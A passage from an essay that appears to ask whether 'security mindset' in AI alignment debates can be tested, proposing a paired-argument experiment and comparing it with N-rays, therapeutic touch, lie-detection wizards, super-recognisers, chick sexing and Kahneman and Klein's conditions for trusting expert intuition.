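Researchers could test the charge directly by writing pairs of arguments that contain the same mistake but reach opposite conclusions. One argument might be that an AI has five safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks, so only one attack in 100,000 will get past them all. The other might be that there are five routes to disaster, each with a 20% chance of happening, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Both calculations assume that the five events are independent. If the description of the system shows that they share a single cause, the correct figures could be as high as 10% for the first and as low as 20% for the second.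 Coral's example of the seven keys involves the same mistake.

The researchers would also need arguments without a mistake, to count false alarms. They could make these by changing the description so that the five things really are independent. All the systems would be imaginary, so optimistic and pessimistic conclusions could both be correct, and nobody could rely on what they already believed about AI.

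Each participant might read 40 arguments, ten of each kind, but never both halves of a pair. They would mark the step they thought was wrong, if any, and say how confident they were. The participants would include people whom defenders of the general claim had named in advance, AI researchers of similar knowledge, and some well-known optimists. Possible results include these:

| Participant | Errors found, safety arguments | Errors found, catastrophe arguments | False alarms, safety arguments | False alarms, catastrophe arguments |
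|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and even-handed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suspicious of everything | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Checks only hopeful arguments carefully | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rejects hopeful conclusions | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All four find eight errors in the safety arguments, so a test that used only such arguments and didn't count false alarms would rate them as equally skilled. The second participant is the sort of person lc describes, who sees threats that aren't there. The third has a skill but doesn't use it on pessimistic arguments, which is what the critics allege.

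One person's results wouldn't prove much. Someone who finds 60% of the errors in both kinds of argument would still show a gap of four or more errors about 11% of the time by luck. The researchers would therefore have to compare groups or test the same people repeatedly.

A pessimist who did worse on the catastrophe arguments could say that safety arguments deserve more attention because missing a flaw in one is more dangerous. The researchers could control for this by setting the same time limit for every argument and paying the same amount for each error found. If the gap disappeared, the pessimist had been choosing to check safety arguments more closely. If it remained, the pessimist would have trouble seeing flaws in arguments they agreed with, and we should trust their rejections of safety plans more than their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

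Nobody appears to have published a test like this with people said to have security mindset, or with arguments about AI. The closest precedent is research on syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion either follows from two premises or doesn't. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

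It is still unclear whether believable conclusions make people reason worse or make them more willing to accept an argument. In *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) used participants' confidence ratings to argue for the second explanation, but other psychologists disputed their analysis. Anyone who runs the test on AI arguments will face the same question, so they should collect confidence ratings from the start.

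## How have other claims of special perception fared when tested?

Scientists have tested several claims, unrelated to AI, that a few people perceive what most people can't, and found some true and others false. We can't use the famous cases to estimate how often such claims are true, because people mostly remember the dramatic ones. The cases are more useful for comparing how believers answered doubters and which tests settled the question.

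### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by watching a small electric spark or a phosphorescent screen, which he thought became slightly brighter when the rays struck it. Other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the rays too. Many physicists saw nothing. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, Blondlot and his supporters answered that these physicists' eyes weren't sensitive enough.

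This was not absurd, since the effect was supposed to be at the limit of visibility and some people do see better than others. Robert Wood, an American physicist who had failed to find the rays in his own laboratory, visited Nancy in 1904. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter Wood then sent to the journal *Nature*. The experimenters showed him a spark whose brightness was supposed to change when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood saw no change, and they blamed his eyes. So he suggested that they watch the spark and tell him when *his* hand was in the way. They never got it right, and they reported changes in brightness while his hand was still.

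Wood could test the experimenters' perception even if his own eyesight was too poor to see what they reported, because he knew where his own hand was.

He also removed the aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The room was dark, so the experimenters didn't notice, and they kept finding the bright points in the same places. When he asked them which way round he had set the prism, they were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, but someone who could tell the difference nine times out of ten would do that badly only one time in a thousand.

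Blondlot's side also had photographs, which seemed not to depend on anyone's eyesight. An experimenter made each pair of images, one with the rays and one without, by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. Wood suspected that the experimenter was unintentionally holding it a fraction of a second longer on one side. He proposed repeating the experiment with two sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and one containing dry paper. The person exposing the plates wouldn't know which screen was in place. Hiding the forecasts from the panel that judges alignment proposals would guard against the same kind of unintentional bias.

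Within months of Wood's letter hardly anyone believed in N-rays, though APS notes that Blondlot never admitted his mistake.

### Therapeutic touch

Practitioners of therapeutic touch, which was popular among American nurses in the 1990s, say they can feel an "energy field" a few centimetres above a patient's skin and treat illness by adjusting it with their hands. Rosa and colleagues (1998), in *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch*, tested whether they can feel it. Each practitioner put both hands through holes at the bottom of a screen. Emily Rosa, who had designed the experiment for a school science fair when she was nine, tossed a coin to choose a hand, held her own hand 8 to 10 centimetres above it, and asked which one she had chosen. The 21 practitioners were right in 123 of 280 trials, or 44%. More experienced practitioners did not do significantly better.

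The team decided before the first trial that anyone who got at least eight out of ten right would pass and take the test again. In the first series, one of the 15 practitioners scored eight, then scored six on the retest. Fifteen people guessing at random would have a 57% chance of producing at least one score of eight or more, so the retest was sensible.

Almost all the practitioners had been confident beforehand, and afterwards they offered explanations for their results. Some said that Emily's hand left a "memory" behind, which made each trial harder than the one before, but the practitioners were right in only seven of the 15 first trials. Others said that the left hand receives energy while the right hand transmits it. In the first series, the practitioners were right 55% of the time when Emily's hand was over their left hand and 38% of the time when it was over their right, but only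 because they tended to answer "left" wherever her hand was. They gave that answer in 55% of the trials when her hand was over the left and in 63% when it was over the right.

Some practitioners had also complained that they had no chance to feel Emily's field before the trials. In a second series, the team let them feel it first and choose which hand she would use. The practitioners got 41% right, and this time they blamed the towel over their hands, dry skin and the television crew filming the test. The first complaint was useful because the team could change the test and see whether the results improved. Testing the later complaints in the same way would have required a third series.

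Healing Touch International, which promotes a variant of the treatment, replied instead that sensing the field is "simply not a requirement", as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of alternative medicine. This may be true, and Emily's experiment did not measure whether the treatment helps patients. But with this reply the organization gives up the claim that practitioners perceive something other people can't. A defender who said that security mindset shows only in judgments about superhuman systems would be making the same retreat.

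Several members of Rosa's team had campaigned against dubious medical treatments, so they weren't neutral. Emily also knew the right answer in each trial and might have given it away, but that would have raised the practitioners' scores.

### Freud and resistance

When a patient rejects a psychoanalyst's interpretation, the analyst may call this "resistance", meaning that the patient is keeping a painful truth out of mind. In his 1925 essay *The Resistances to Psycho-Analysis*, Freud explained much of the public hostility to his theory in the same way. Popper thought that a theory protected like this could never be shown to be wrong.

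In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud discussed the complaint that the analyst claims to be right whether the patient agrees or disagrees. He answered that a good analyst takes neither a "yes" nor a "no" at face value, and waits to see what the patient later remembers or says. That is fairer, but the analyst still decides what the later remarks mean.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that Freud's theory is testable, contrary to Popper's claim. For example, Freud thought that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. If so, paranoia should become less common in societies that stop condemning homosexuality, because fewer people will repress it. Researchers can test this by counting cases. Freud also published a paper in 1915 about a patient whose case, according to its title, ran counter to his theory of paranoia. He went on to argue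 that her case fit the theory, but he evidently knew what kind of case would contradict it.

Grünbaum thought psychoanalysis was testable but badly supported, since most of the evidence for it came from sessions in which patients could pick up what the analyst expected to hear. I think a critic of security mindset should likewise argue that Coral's claims are testable but badly supported.

### Lie-detection wizards

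Bower, in *Lie defectives*, describes a large analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who found that nearly everyone does about as well as chance at telling whether a stranger is lying, including people with long experience of liars. Two other psychologists, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman, claimed to have found a few exceptions, whom they called wizards. O'Sullivan said that wizardry "seems magical if you don't have it" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). She told reporters that she and her colleagues had shown videotapes to 13,000 people and found 14 "ultimate experts".

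Coral could have said that about security mindset. But O'Sullivan and Ekman chose their wizards by test scores, so a doubter could challenge the tests without proving he was a wizard himself.

Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection “Wizards”*, argue that chance could explain the wizards' results. Ekman, in *Wizards of Lie Detection*, describes a test in which people watched ten speakers, half of them lying, and writes that about 5% of viewers did better than chance. If "better than chance" means eight or more right answers, 5.5% of people would do that well by tossing a coin for each speaker.

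If all 13,000 people had taken three tests of this kind and guessed every answer, about 112 of them would have scored at least 80% on two or more tests, which is one standard that researchers have used for an expert. Only about two would have done so on all three. The strength of the argument from chance therefore depends a great deal on the exact standard and on how many people took each test. O'Sullivan replied in *Unicorns or Tiger Woods* (2007) that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how she and Ekman identified their experts, and that they had relied on a theoretical distribution of scores when they should have used the real one.

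College students' results are also evidence against the argument from chance. Thousands of students have taken such tests, and none met the standard of 80% on two out of three. If high scores were due to luck, students should get them as often as detectives do. The students might just be worse on average, though, so it is better to give the apparent experts new tests. In one later experiment, two correctional officers judged videotaped statements by paroled felons. They were over 80% accurate in a first assessment and 90% accurate in a second, and they weren't especially inclined to call people liars. The second score is stronger evidence of skill because it wasn't used to select them. A few people may well have the skill, but results from two officers are weak evidence for it.

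### Super-recognisers

The evidence for unusual skill with faces is much better. Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama, in *Super-recognizers* (2009), tested four people who said they were far better than most at recognising faces. All four did better than everyone in the comparison group on two very different tests, one of which involved identifying celebrities from photographs taken before they became famous.

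Later research has confirmed the ability in larger groups. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* compares 32 super-recognisers with 32 people of typical ability. The super-recognisers were better at perceiving, matching and remembering faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* finds that super-recognisers are about as accurate as professional forensic examiners at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and far more accurate when they have only two seconds to look.

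*UNSW Face Test*, which presents a tool for finding people who are unusually good at recognising faces, summarises research on differences in this ability. The differences are stable when people repeat the tests, carry over from one face task to another, and are separable from general intelligence. Coral says much the same about security mindset, and the research on face recognition shows that claims like hers can be tested.

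*UNSW Face Test* also reports that ability with faces follows a bell curve, so super-recognisers are not a separate kind of person. They make up only 2–3% of the population because researchers set the cutoff near the top. If security mindset is similar, Maxwell was right to suspect a continuum, and Coral could still be right that very few people have as much of it as a difficult project needs.

Researchers still disagree about who counts as a super-recogniser, a person unusually good at recognising faces, and the way they select people can exaggerate the difference from everyone else. In *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain*, super-recognisers scored between 92 and 100 on the long form of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, while typical people scored between 50 and 85. But researchers often use this test to identify super-recognisers, so the selection creates part of the gap.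 Both groups also had to notice when a picture was the same as the one before. With faces, super-recognisers were right 87% of the time and typical people 74%. With pictures of other things, the figures were 86% and 78%, so the advantage may not be limited to faces.

Many early studies of superior face recognition relied on a single test, as *Applied screening tests for the detection of superior face recognition* points out, and some people will do well on any one test by luck. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a better procedure, in which researchers chose seven people based on their own reports and an online matching test, then gave them five standard face tests and three tests with other objects.

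Even a well-established skill may not carry over as far as people expect. *EGEFACE* describes an experiment in which many people who scored above 95 on the Cambridge test did no better than the comparison group when they had to recognise faces after a delay. Recognising a face immediately and recognising it later seem more alike than breaking into a program and predicting what a superhuman AI will do.

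### Smelling Parkinson's disease and sexing chicks

Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Scotland, noticed that her husband had developed a musky smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. Much later she met other patients and noticed the same smell on them. Tilo Kunath, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, gave her 12 worn T-shirts to smell, six from patients and six from people without the disease. She correctly identified all six patients, but said one of the other six had the disease as well. Doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's about eight months later.

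A random choice of seven shirts would include all six patients' shirts less than 1% of the time. Chemists have since found several substances whose levels differ in the skin oil of people with Parkinson's, so Milne's sense of smell is no longer the only evidence.

Her apparent mistake resembles a prediction of failure that hasn't come true yet. She got credit for it because she had named one man and one disease, so a diagnosis could show she was right.

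If a doubter had smelled the shirts and noticed nothing, Milne could have told him that his nose wasn't sensitive enough, and she would probably have been right. Blondlot's supporters said almost the same to people who couldn't see N-rays. So when a defender tells critics that they lack the skill, we can't tell from that reply alone whether the defender is right. Wood and Kunath tested the claims without having to decide whether the doubters could see or smell anything.

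Chick sexing is a common example of a skill that experts often struggle to put into words. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Experts examine each chick's vent and sort many hundreds an hour with very few errors. Anyone can check their accuracy once the chicks have grown and their sex is obvious.

Chick sexing also turned out to be less mysterious than it seemed. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar wrote short instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, with help from an expert who had sorted tens of millions of chicks. Beginners who were shown photographs of difficult cases did only a little better than chance before reading the instructions. Afterwards they got about 84% right, which was as well as professionals did with the same photographs. This is a reason to doubt that a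 skill is unteachable just because the people who have it can't explain it, though it doesn't mean that a page of instructions makes someone an expert with live chicks at full speed.

### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and used it to train beginners.

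Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

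A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker is regular because good bets win more often over many hands. Kahneman and Klein don't think long-range political forecasting takes place in a regular environment. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts were no better at it than untrained people who read the newspapers.

Feedback can also mislead. In one account, a physician in the early 20th century often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. He was repeatedly right because he was infecting the patients himself.

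Feeling certain about a judgment is little evidence that it is right. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he went on feeling just as certain. This weakens Coral's advice to try to produce ideas that feel deep, because wrong intuitions may feel deep too.

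Kahneman and Klein think talent matters. Bobby Fischer saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but they could see he was right once he showed them. If security mindset is a similar talent, competent people who lack it should often be able to understand a flaw after someone points it out, as they can with Hay's objection to AIXI.

### Software and superhuman AI

Both conditions hold fairly well for people who break software. Programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake, such as forgetting to check the length of a password, so there are regularities to learn. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, and may get thousands of such results in a year.

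People who defend systems get worse feedback. If a system goes three years without a known break-in, it may be secure, or nobody may have tried, or somebody may have broken in without being noticed. A reviewer who rejects weak-looking designs gets even less feedback, because her company never builds them and she never finds out which would have been secure.

Kahneman and Klein say that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and call this "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. An excellent attacker could be a poor judge of which designs will last. Neither he nor the people who hire him would easily notice where his skill stops.

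Whether people can develop real intuition about AI security depends largely on which systems the proposal covers. Researchers who attack the safeguards on present models have a good chance, because they get results within hours and the same tricks often work again. Nobody has had any feedback about systems more capable than people. Firefighters may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kahneman and Klein mention crews at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding of the steel supports had unexpected damage. The crews knew a lot about fires but had never had a chance to learn how that building would behave.

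Someone who has only seen weak systems can't have learned by practice how far the patterns they saw extend to strong ones. A defender could argue, perhaps correctly, that the environment is more regular than it looks. On this view, experience with weak systems teaches us about strong ones because anything that searches hard enough will find the gaps in its instructions, whether it is a burglar, a simulated cyclist or a superintelligence.

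People can reason their way to correct conclusions about things that nobody has experienced, and if they write the reasoning down, others can check it without trusting their special perception. The defender could also say that the case for pessimism is an argument of this kind, and that these conditions apply only to intuition. But the ability that Yudkowsky claims for himself is opaque even to him, and Kahneman and Klein would want to see a history of practice and feedback for that kind of ability.

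They also recommend a "premortem", which might give ordinary teams some of what security mindset is supposed to provide. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they are told to treat the failure as certain. Someone still has to work out which criticisms are correct, because the exercise will produce reasons for failure even if the plan is sound.

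### The cases compared

Security mindset has two rows in the table because outsiders can check a verdict about software today but can't yet check one about AI beyond human ability. The third column shows whether the people judging were kept from knowing the answer, and the fourth shows whether there is an independent criterion for who has the skill.

| Claim | Outcome that outsiders can check? | Masked test? | Holders chosen without using their verdict? | Failure agreed beforehand? |
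|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Yes, where Wood put his hand or the prism | Yes | No, seeing the rays was the proof of good eyes | No |
| Therapeutic touch | Yes, which hand Emily chose | Yes | Yes, by training and practice | The testers set a pass mark, but practitioners explained failures afterwards |
| Psychoanalytic resistance | Sometimes, such as how common paranoia is | Not in ordinary sessions | No, rejecting an interpretation can count as resistance | No |
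| Lie-detection wizards | Yes, who was lying | Yes | Yes, by test scores | Partly, the two sides dispute the allowance for luck |
| Super-recognisers | Yes, whose face it is | Yes | Yes, by test scores | Mostly, though cut-offs vary |
| Milne and Parkinson's disease | Yes, a diagnosis | Yes | Yes, she volunteered for a test of her own ability | Mostly, though one diagnosis came later |
| Chick sexing | Yes, the grown bird | Yes, the sorter can't know the answer in advance | Yes, by accuracy | Yes |
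| Security mindset, judging software | Yes, whether an attack works | Possible, but nobody seems to have tested the people named in the alignment debate | Yes, by flaws found in other systems | Possible, if the designer states what the system should withstand |
| Security mindset, judging AI beyond human ability | Not yet | Not yet | Only by results on software or present AI, which may not carry over | No |
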